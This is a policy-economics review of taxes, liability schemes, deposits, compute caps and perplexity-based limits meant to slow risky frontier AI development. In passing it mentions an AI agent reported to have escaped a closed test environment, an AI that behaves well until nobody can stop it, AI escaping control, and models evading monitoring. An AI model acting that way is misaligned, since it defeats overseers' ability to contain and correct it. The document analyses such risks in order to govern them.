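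The proposal would improve estimates of cost, but the Treasury asks insurers to estimate losses, not probabilities. Insurers also know most about smaller disasters, which add the least to the charge. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. If a training run added one in a million to the probability of such a loss, the charge would be $240,000. For the same added probability of extinction, the charge would be $80 billion, so even a very good estimate of the smaller disaster would hardly change the total.

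Financial markets also fail to price extinction risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* discusses catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high yield but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. The yield on a bond tied to a large AI-enabled cyberattack would contain a market estimate of the attack's probability, but the yield on a bond tied to extinction would not, because investors have no reason to demand compensation for losing money they wouldn't be alive to spend.

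In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a mandatory fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts, and describes it as a kind of Pigouvian tax. The government would put a value on each type of disaster, and the experts would estimate its probability within a given time for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. The survey would include AI developers because they know things that outsiders do not, but the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

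Trout would encourage honest answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will say, and they earn more for an answer that is more common than people predicted. If respondents expect 10 per cent of the group to choose "one in a million" and 30 per cent do, those who chose it receive a bonus. The method rewards honesty and effort, but it cannot reward accuracy, since the payments never depend on whether a disaster happens.

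Honest experts could still disagree by a factor of thousands, and the government would have to combine their estimates into one fee. Suppose five experts estimate the probability of catastrophe added by a run at 1 in 100 million, 1 in 10 million, 1 in 1 million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The median estimate gives a fee of $80 billion. But a Pigouvian tax equals expected harm, so if the government trusts all five equally, it should use the average. That gives a fee of about $1.8 trillion, nine tenths of which comes from the most pessimistic expert's estimate.

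## Whether a tax on AI developers would correct their incentives

Even if a government knew exactly how much risk each training run added and taxed it accordingly, AI developers might still not make the right choices. A developer may think the regulator exaggerates the danger, may be unable to pay for the harm, and may be competing for gains that go mostly to whoever finishes first. By contrast, a factory owner who pays a smoke tax can see what the smoke does, expects to be there to pay the bill, and can usually slow production without losing the whole business to a rival. Economists have modelled all three of the developer's problems since 2023, and a tax addresses some of them much better than others.

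### Different taxes for different uses

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies an economy in which every sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can go back to the old technology, but others cannot, and the damage there continues. Firms bear only part of that damage, so they switch too early.

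A tax on each sector's use of the technology corrects this. Before the disaster, the right yearly tax is

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g).

Here μ is the probability that a disaster will ever happen, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, so μλ is the hazard rate. η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. Q is the quality of the technology, δ is the yearly damage to society per unit of quality, and γ is the part of that damage the firm bears. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus the technology's growth rate g gives the present value of a loss that grows every year.

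In one example, the probability that a disaster is coming is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it is expected in 20 years. Half of the sectors would then be stuck with the technology. The discount rate is 4 per cent and the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year. For a sector where the damage would be four times yearly output and the firm would bear half of it, the tax starts at 71 per cent of the sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming has fallen to about 8 per cent, and the tax to 30 per cent of output. Under the best policy, the technology reaches every sector after about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead, this takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it.

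If a government cannot set a separate tax rate for each sector, a single rate achieves the best outcome only if the sectors that would harm society most would also suffer most themselves. Disinformation may be an exception, since it could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A single tax delays adoption in every sector without changing the order in which sectors adopt, so a social media company would still adopt the technology before a hospital that bears more of the harm from its own mistakes. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough. In their main case, some such ban is always better than no policy, and they find that combining a ban with a single tax is generally better than using either alone.

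The model's weakest assumption is that the disaster is equally likely however many sectors adopt the technology. The tax therefore covers only the extra damage that adoption would cause if the disaster happened, a component that van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw called "raising the stakes" in their carbon tax. It leaves out the marginal hazard, meaning the increase in the probability of disaster, which is the main concern with a training run that makes a catastrophe more likely.

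### Developers who disagree with the regulator

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that everyone agrees on the probability of disaster. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) drop this assumption in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a single developer is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm from its AI system. The developer can release the system to everyone at once or first test it on a limited number of users.

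Suppose a system would earn its developer $100 million. The regulator thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of doing $2 billion of harm, while the developer thinks the chance is 1 per cent. If the developer has to pay for any harm afterwards, it expects to pay $20 million, so it releases the system. The regulator expects $200 million of harm, and charging the developer that amount in advance would prevent the release.

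A tax charged in advance works less well when the developer is deciding how much testing to do. An optimistic developer expects good results that will let it sell the system, so it values a test more than the regulator does and tests the system on too many people. The tax could correct for this only if it depended on what the developer believes, which the regulator cannot observe. If the regulator asked, the developer could reduce its bill by pretending to be more pessimistic than it is.

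Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead. The regulator first allows a full release if the expected harm is small, and otherwise caps the number of test users. After seeing the results, it either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs, because an optimistic developer always wants to go at least as far as the rule allows.

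The best number of test users is

n = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)),

as long as this is no more than κ, the number that makes the test certain to be informative. N is the population, and Λ compares the value of the information with the cost of exposing one more person. With n users, the test is informative with probability (n/κ)^α. If N is a million, κ is 100,000, α is a half and the regulator puts Λ at 0.1, the limit is 25,000 users, and the test has an even chance of being informative. A developer who puts Λ at 0.2 would want to test the system on all 100,000.

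This argument for a quantity limit differs from Weitzman's 1974 argument, in which firms knew more than the regulator about their costs. Here the regulator doesn't know how much harm the firm expects. A tax can achieve the same result as the two-stage rule, but only if it confiscates the revenue of any developer who departs from the limit. Kaplow and Shavell described a cap as a tax schedule of this kind.

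The rule has some precedent in finance. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began to let firms test new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have done something similar. But a regulator can withdraw a bad loan product before it does much damage. The model assumes that regulators can do the same with AI, so it does not cover a system that causes a catastrophe during the test, or one that thieves copy before the regulator can withdraw it. The model also evaluates every outcome using society's beliefs. If the developer is optimistic because it knows more than the regulator, the rule makes no use of that knowledge.

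### A catastrophe that every competitor shares

Guerreiro and colleagues' developer has no rivals. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people. Deployment costs I. The system is safe with probability π and is then worth V, of which the player who deploys second receives a share S. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss of D. The expected payoffs are

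first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player deploys as soon as being first is at least as good as being second. Setting the two payoffs equal removes (1 − π)D, because it is on both sides, and leaves

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect when the players deploy. If they cared about their joint payoff, they would wait until V reached (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. The table assumes that deployment costs $100 billion, the system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and the winner takes everything.

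| Loss to each player from a catastrophe | Value at which the players deploy | Value at which they should deploy |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $111 billion | $333 billion |
| $10 trillion | $111 billion | $2.3 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $111 billion | $22 trillion |

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. With a loss of $10 trillion, the region runs from $111 billion to $1.2 trillion.

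The cancellation depends on assuming that a player who holds back does not change the risk, because the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. If holding back made the eventual system even slightly safer, D would reappear in the condition. In the $10 trillion case, if waiting cut the risk from 10 to 9 per cent, a player would deploy only for a value above $222 billion, instead of $111 billion. But a player who thinks the rival's system has an 11 per cent chance of being unsafe would deploy its own at any value above zero, to prevent the greater danger. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap", and a larger catastrophe makes it worse.

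Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse a race in which slowing down does reduce the risk. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, g, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous it is to race:

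- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety improving at half the firms' top speed, these limits are 0.5 and 1. A large enough danger can therefore restrain a race without government intervention. Fudenberg and Koh do not model a tax, but they note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they bore any of society's losses. Their result relies on the assumptions that safety knowledge improves at the same rate whatever the firms do, and that there is no danger as long as capability stays within the safe limit.

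Tan shows that a developer's own fear of the catastrophe may not slow it down, because its rival suffers the same loss and the loss cancels out of the equation. A charge that only the deploying developer pays does not cancel, so Tan's result is not an argument against a tax either.

### How far a charge could slow the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives some idea of how far a charge could correct developers' incentives. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that moves faster earns profits sooner and has a better chance of winning the market. A catastrophe would destroy all three labs, but each one considers only its own loss.

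Gan does not discuss a tax, but in one version of the model, each of the three labs takes into account all the danger its speed adds for the group. A charge for the harm to the other two labs would have this effect. The table compares this version with removing the reward for being first, and with a common rule that sets one pace to maximise the labs' joint profit. Gan ran the model under two assumptions about how dangerous the race is.

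| Case | Chance of catastrophe, more dangerous race | Chance of catastrophe, less dangerous race |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 75% | 25% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 33% | about 8% |
| No reward for being first | 12% | about 10% |
| Common rule | 6% | 4% |

The charge removes more than half of the risk in both cases, but it slows the labs less than the common rule does because they still compete for the market. A full Pigouvian charge would also cover harm to people outside the industry. Gan's formulas imply that if a catastrophe harmed society eleven times as much as it harmed the labs, charging them for all of the harm would slow them to about the pace of the common rule. The harm from extinction would be far more than eleven times the labs' own loss, so a competitive prize does not by itself make the tax ineffective, provided that the labs can pay.

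These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. The 75 per cent risk comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as do the 18 months that the labs take to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms every human expert. Gan also holds safety spending fixed at 5 per cent of computing power. A charge would have to apply to every lab. If only one of the three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others would cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. A tax in a single country could have a similarly limited effect.

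Gan finds that publishing all research immediately would slow the labs as much as the common rule would, because no lab could get ahead of the others. But the danger in the model is AI that escapes control, and the model leaves out foreign competitors and people who might use published research to do harm.

### More firms and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that choose how to divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous when it does. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

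A tax that leaves firms with fewer resources always delays AGI. It also makes AGI safer if the industry has more than the critical number of firms. Below that number, the tax can make AGI more dangerous, because firms with more to spend would have put enough of it into safety to reduce the risk. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda says that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources" and suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

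This is a reason to be cautious about taxing computing power in an industry with a handful of leading developers, since nobody knows whether their number is above or below the critical number. The concern does not apply to a charge on risk itself, which a firm could reduce by spending more on safety. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms in models of this kind choose once and cannot adjust later. Real developers can speed up when a rival does, or slow down after a frightening test result.

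### A fee that developers might choose to pay

Every tax discussed so far needs a government that can enforce it, and no government has authority over all developers. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary version. An independent body would arrange deals in which labs share computing power, data or research. Each deal would speed up AI development, so the body would charge a fee equal to the resulting increase in expected loss. It would spend the money on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

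Kapelko uses Tan's model, in which longer safety research lowers the risk. If ten years of research would reduce the risk to 10 per cent, one month less research would raise it by about 0.19 percentage points. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the fee for a deal that brings deployment forward by a month is therefore about $19 billion.

Labs would pay the fee only if it was less than both the value of the deal and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. Kapelko expects large labs to meet these conditions easily. But the fee rises in proportion to the loss. If the catastrophe were extinction, at a loss of $80,000 trillion, the fee for the same month would be about $150 trillion, and no lab would join. The fee also covers only the extra speed from the deals and leaves the existing race untaxed.

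Kapelko analyses another weakness of the proposal in detail. Research that makes AI safer often also makes it more capable. If too much of the money ends up raising capabilities, each deal speeds up the race by more than it improves safety, so arranging more deals makes matters worse.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

Liability would make developers pay after an accident, so nobody would have to estimate the risk in advance. But the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell described in 1986, makes liability less effective for the largest harms, because once a penalty takes everything a firm owns, raising it further has no effect.

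Suppose a developer with assets of $500 billion has a 1 per cent risk of causing a $10 trillion accident, and could halve that risk for $20 billion. This would reduce the expected harm by $50 billion, so society would want the developer to do it. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so halving the risk reduces its expected liability by only $2.5 billion, and it would not spend the $20 billion. Raising the penalty to $100 trillion would not change its decision, and after an extinction nobody would be left to collect a penalty.

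A charge imposed before the harm can avoid this problem because it equals the expected harm, which is much smaller than the harm itself. The developer in the example would owe $100 billion, or $50 billion if it halved the risk, so it would spend the $20 billion on the safety measure. But this works only if the regulator can tell that the measure has reduced the risk. If the accident would cause extinction, even a charge in advance could be more than any company could pay.

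Tan suggests that developers deposit capital with an independent custodian before they deploy a system. They would get it back once the system had proved safe, but forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. Tan calculates that the deposit must be twice the loss to each player, or $20 trillion if each would lose $10 trillion, and concedes that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe. But Tan derives this figure from a formula in which the developer forfeits the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If the developer forfeits it for any uncertified deployment, as Tan proposes, a deposit equal to the expected harm is enough, which is $2 trillion at a risk of 10 per cent.

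Most developers could not afford even the smaller deposit. The scheme also depends on the certificate being reliable, because a developer whose dangerous system passes the tests loses nothing. Tan also warns that a developer might willingly forfeit the deposit if winning the race would give it dominance over everyone else. He therefore suggests combining the deposit with an agreement to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48 per cent of the prize for both players to wait as long as they should.

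The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would instead charge developers for the risk of catastrophe when their systems cause smaller accidents. If an accident shared a cause with a possible catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened. Suppose an AI system ignores its instructions and does $100 million of damage, and one $10 trillion catastrophe occurs for every 10,000 such accidents. Each accident then corresponds to $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm, for which no court could ever collect damages after a catastrophe. If the court adds this amount, the developer pays $1.1 billion and has a strong reason to fix the common cause.

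The court would have to estimate how many small accidents there are for each catastrophe. That is hardly easier than estimating the risk for a tax, although the court would at least have a real accident to study. Developers might conceal the small accidents, or prevent them without fixing the cause of the large one. An AI system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would cause no small accidents first. If the possible catastrophe were human extinction, the same ratio would add $8 trillion to the damages, and the developer would again be judgment-proof. American courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the law would have to change.

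Punitive damages suit failures that happen often on a small scale and occasionally on a large one. For a catastrophe without smaller precedents, developers have to pay beforehand for the payment to affect their incentives.

### What the charge should fall on

Governments can most easily tax measures of scale, such as chips, electricity or the computing power used in a training run. A tax on computing power gives developers a reason to train smaller models, but not to make a model of a given size safer. Two developers that use the same amount pay the same tax, even if one's model is ten times as dangerous as the other's. The tax also makes safety research more expensive, because that research needs computing power.

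A charge for inadequate safety alone would not cover how fast labs develop AI. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. The reduction is limited because the labs respond by raising the share they devote to making AI more capable from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 per cent.

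The American tax on ozone-depleting chemicals dealt with a simpler version of this problem by multiplying the pounds of each chemical by the damage a pound does to ozone. A comparable AI tax would multiply the size of a training run by a risk factor for the resulting model. Independent tests of the model's dangerous abilities and inspections of the developer's security could help determine the factor, and a developer with good results could get a partial refund. But nobody can measure an AI model's danger the way chemists can measure how much ozone a pound of CFC-12 destroys. Developers would improve whatever the tests covered, which would reduce the danger only as far as the tests reflected it.

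The charge should also apply to models that a company uses only internally. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer firms can hide their progress, the harder it is for them to restrain each other, because one can build a lead before its rival notices. A tax due only on release would give developers another reason not to release their most powerful systems.

The AI taxes that American politicians proposed in 2026 are mostly about revenue, jobs and electricity bills. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include catastrophic risk among the costs that AI imposes on other people, but the proposals they describe have other aims. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to start a public wealth fund with a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies. Senator Mark Kelly proposed that technology firms contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia's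 lawmakers approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, apparently the first of its kind in the United States.

Faivre and Cen argue that taxes have a practical advantage over other regulation, because Congress can pass major tax laws with a simple majority. They also suggest using the revenue to pay for government oversight of AI, which could include the testing needed to charge companies for risk. But the tax Sanders proposed would not reward a company for making its models safer, and a tax on electricity would reward it only for using less power.

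## Caps, bans and conditional limits on AI development

A charge on AI developers would rest on a probability that nobody can measure, and for the worst harms it would exceed what any company owns. Some researchers, and now some developers, therefore prefer a limit. The argument for a hard limit has five premises:

- A catastrophe from AI would be irreversible.
- Nobody can estimate the added risk well enough to put a price on it.
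- The limit can fall on something that inspectors can measure.
- Governments can enforce it on every developer.
- Its cost is tolerable.

### From a fixed cap to conditional limits

The simplest limit is a cap on the computing power used in one training run. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) sets out a plan that dates from the time of Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. The plan would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations worldwide, except in a single international laboratory. Companies planning somewhat smaller runs would have to show that those runs were safe, and most other AI work could continue as before.

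Miotti described the cap of 10²⁴ operations as around the size of ChatGPT. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the cap was already below the largest models of its time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites research showing that the computing power used for training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace, a leading model of late 2026 would use 256 times (2⁸) as much as one of late 2022. The cap was proposed to stop the next generation of models, but it would now outlaw training models like those that companies already sell.

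Newer proposals try to slow development without fixing one permanent number. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests four options to the American government, starting with the simplest:

- a temporary pause, during which companies could use their chips only to serve customers
- compute floors, such as at least 70 per cent of computing power for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research
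- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research
- a monthly risk ceiling, under which each company may add no more than, for example, 1 per cent a month to the probability of an existential catastrophe.

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick for safety standards. Developers would agree on common limits and promise not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal. They would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before each step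 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Extinction is irreversible, and a lasting loss of control over AI might be too. The AI Futures Project points out that regulators cannot learn from such a failure afterwards, so they have to judge the danger beforehand. With most other harms from AI, such as a cyberattack or a mistake by a medical program, people can often repair the damage and courts can award compensation. The argument therefore supports limits only on systems that might cause irreversible harm.

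Even then, irreversibility is a reason to wait only if waiting makes the harm less likely. Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard builds up with every month that a model of a given capability exists. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model, however long the move takes. If safety research achieved nothing, the cumulative hazard over the whole of development would be

H = ∫ h(F)t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

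F is capability, which rises from 0 to 1. The state hazard per month is h, the step hazard per unit of capability is k, and t′ is the number of months the lab spends on each unit of capability. Slower progress increases the total state hazard (the first integral) and leaves the total step hazard (the second) unchanged, so it only adds danger.

Gan applies this to the AI Futures Project's scenario of 18 months at full speed with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If safety research is useless, the compute floors raise that risk by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, but only because chips accumulate during the pause and the lab then passes through the most dangerous levels faster. If moving faster made each step more dangerous, the pause could do harm.

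Gan also tried ten versions of how safety research might work, and the floors lowered the probability of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for someone who expects safety research to succeed at least partly than for someone who thinks it hopeless.

### A ceiling on a risk that nobody can price

Experts disagree too much about the risk for a government to set a usable tax rate, but a monthly risk ceiling relies on the same experts. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, several outside assessors would work inside each company, and the government would average their estimates. They can be less precise under a ceiling than under a tax, because they only have to judge whether the risk is above or below the limit. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.01, 0.1 and 5 per cent, the average is 1.7 per cent and the company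 must slow down. If the highest estimate fell to 4 per cent, it would still have to slow down, whereas a tax based on the average would fall by about a fifth.

The suggested ceiling is very high. At $10 million a life, a 1 per cent chance of extinction is an expected loss of $800 trillion. The ceiling would let each company impose that loss every month without paying anything, whereas a corrective tax would put the company out of business. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the ceiling is high and notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It argues that the alternative is worse. In its example, the United States could reduce the 75 per cent risk to about 40 per cent while staying ahead of China, but could not bring it close to zero.

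A monthly ceiling also does not limit the total risk. Three companies that each add 1 per cent a month for 18 months run a combined risk of 42 per cent. If they obey the ceiling but take 30 months, the risk can reach 60 per cent. A limit on each company's total risk would avoid this.

Gan asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on danger and a deadline, where the deadline reflects how soon a foreign rival would catch up. With a ceiling of 4.9 per cent a month, the final model in the scenario would be 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 of the 30 months available even if every chip were used for it. If the research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule. Nobody has measured this productivity,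 so setting a ceiling involves an unknown much like the marginal hazard in setting a tax.

With a conditional limit, the regulator doesn't need to know in advance how capable a dangerous model would be, only whether today's safeguards are good enough for the next one. But somebody still has to set the first limit, and neither OpenAI proposal specifies where it should be. The condition for lifting it may also be hard to meet. Commenting on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman writes that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If so, a conditional limit would in practice become a ban once a lab reached it.

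### What inspectors can measure

Inspectors can count chips, so computing power is an obvious thing to limit. But a fixed cap becomes looser as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves each year, then after five years the cap allows models that would have needed 32 times the capped amount when it was set.

A cap on computing power would not stop algorithms from improving. In 2025 Peter Barnett studied 36 algorithmic advances behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power each advance took to develop. About half would have been possible even if developers had been limited to the computing power used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to eight advanced chips. A compute cap would therefore have to fall over time, like the limits on CFCs, to keep the same level of danger out of reach.

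Perplexity measures the result of training, so it also captures better algorithms. To calculate it, researchers give a model text that it has not seen before. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model's loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

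OpenAI's published losses fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to less than 0.8 for its newest models. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be, so that range is a poor guide to the loss at which models become dangerous.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit (summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). Loss misses the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Labs can change the measured loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

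Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models supports the first objection.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, despite almost three years of progress between them.

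A limit on perplexity would slow development somewhat. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose developers publish their parameters. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models. Those companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning under a cap, so the slowdown could be smaller.

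Comparing different labs' models is harder than comparing models from one lab. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference but would not prevent deliberate cheating. A lab could make a model slightly worse at predicting the test text with little effect on its useful skills. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be even easier to game.

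A limit based on perplexity is therefore weak on its own but reasonable as one of several. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on this than the exchange suggests, because Pachocki's limits would also use "other measurements", and Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Enforcement at home and abroad

The Altman and Brockman proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Miotti had criticised earlier voluntary commitments because a company could abandon its promises if it thought a competitor was behaving recklessly. A company that keeps its promises alone can also fall behind. OpenAI says that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that it lost ground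 to competitors as a result.

A government can do more within its own borders. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could make companies slow down with little preparation, and that auditors could check how each company uses its chips. The auditors would have to watch for subtle evasion. For example, a company that must use 70 per cent of its computing power to serve customers could have a customer generate training data and send it back. It could also describe capability research as safety research, since much real research is both.

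To discourage companies from using the safety share to improve capabilities, the AI Futures Project would make them publish the work they do with it. A company that did so anyway would then be helping its competitors. But companies might keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

Foreign rivals limit how long a national cap can last. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped, and Gan uses this estimate for the 12-month deadline. The project also argues that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and weaker algorithms to steal. But a limit on finished models does not stop a company from improving its algorithms. Stein-Perlman warns that these improvements would accumulate, and that if China stole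 them, the United States would probably end its slowdown suddenly.

Enforcing the limit on a few companies in one country therefore looks feasible for about a year. A permanent ban would need an agreement among all the governments whose companies could reach the limit.

### What customers would give up

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates how much safety a regulator could obtain for a limited loss to customers. A lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At first their shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces the hazard rate:

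λ = [h(F) + k(F)F′]e^(−S).

F′ is the speed at which capability grows, and h and k are again the state and step hazards. The regulator chooses the three shares over time to minimise the cumulative hazard,

H = ∫ λ dt,

which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). The choice has two constraints. Customers may lose only a fixed amount of services, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

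In the main case, customers may lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. A good policy is to shift computing power from customers to safety early, when models are weaker and customers lose less. This reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the probability starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent.

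Capability research continues at full speed under this policy. The rules Gan tested that also slowed it lowered the probability by less than one further percentage point. The result therefore supports a minimum level of safety research rather than a cap on capability research. It assumes that once development is complete, customers can use the chips that capability research no longer needs, so any delay harms them greatly. If they cannot, or if society will accept losses about three times as large, it is better to take some computing power from capability research as well.

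The fall to 51 per cent also depends on how well safety research works. Gan sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. This setting is based on an interpretation of the AI Futures Project's judgement, not on measurement. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when development ends.

Besides depriving customers of services, a limit on AI development could delay advances that save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 600,000 more deaths. If we count only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. The delay would need to remove only a small fraction of the total risk if that risk is 5 per cent, but three quarters of it if the risk is 0.01 per cent.

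### The price implied by a limit

A limit on AI implies a minimum value for the harm it prevents, just as a carbon budget does. Suppose a cap stops a training run that would be worth $5 billion to the company and its customers. If extinction is a loss of $80,000 trillion, the cap is worthwhile as long as the run would have raised the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 16 million. The regulator only needs to judge whether the added risk exceeds that threshold.

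This test is weak because almost any limit passes it. By the same reasoning, a government should stop an $8 million research project that adds more than 1 in 10 billion to the probability of extinction, and nobody can show that a project is safer than that. As with the safe minimum standard, the decision to impose a limit therefore depends mostly on a judgement about which costs are tolerable.

The implied price can also show that a limit is too loose. When shares are constant and customers have already given up about two months of services, giving up another month would, by Gan's figures, lower the probability of catastrophe by roughly 6 percentage points. A regulator who stops there acts as if a permanent loss of human control were no worse than losing about 16 months of AI services. Hardly anyone would defend that valuation, so the budget makes more sense as a guess about what customers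 and voters will accept.

If a government capped the total computing power for capability research and let companies trade permits, the cap's implied price would become visible as the amount companies would pay to do more research. Trading would undermine a cap on the size of single training runs, because a company could buy other companies' permits and carry out the very large run that the cap is meant to prevent.

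### AI and the conditions for a phaseout

The phaseouts of CFCs and leaded gasoline succeeded under four conditions that advanced AI meets only in part.

| Condition | CFCs and leaded gasoline | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Users can find substitutes | Other refrigerants and other ways to raise octane | Older models, and safer designs that hardly exist yet |
| Few companies make the product | A small number of chemical firms and a few hundred refineries | A few leading laboratories, but thieves can copy a model |
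| Inspectors can measure it | Laboratories can weigh the harmful substance | Inspectors can count chips but cannot measure danger |
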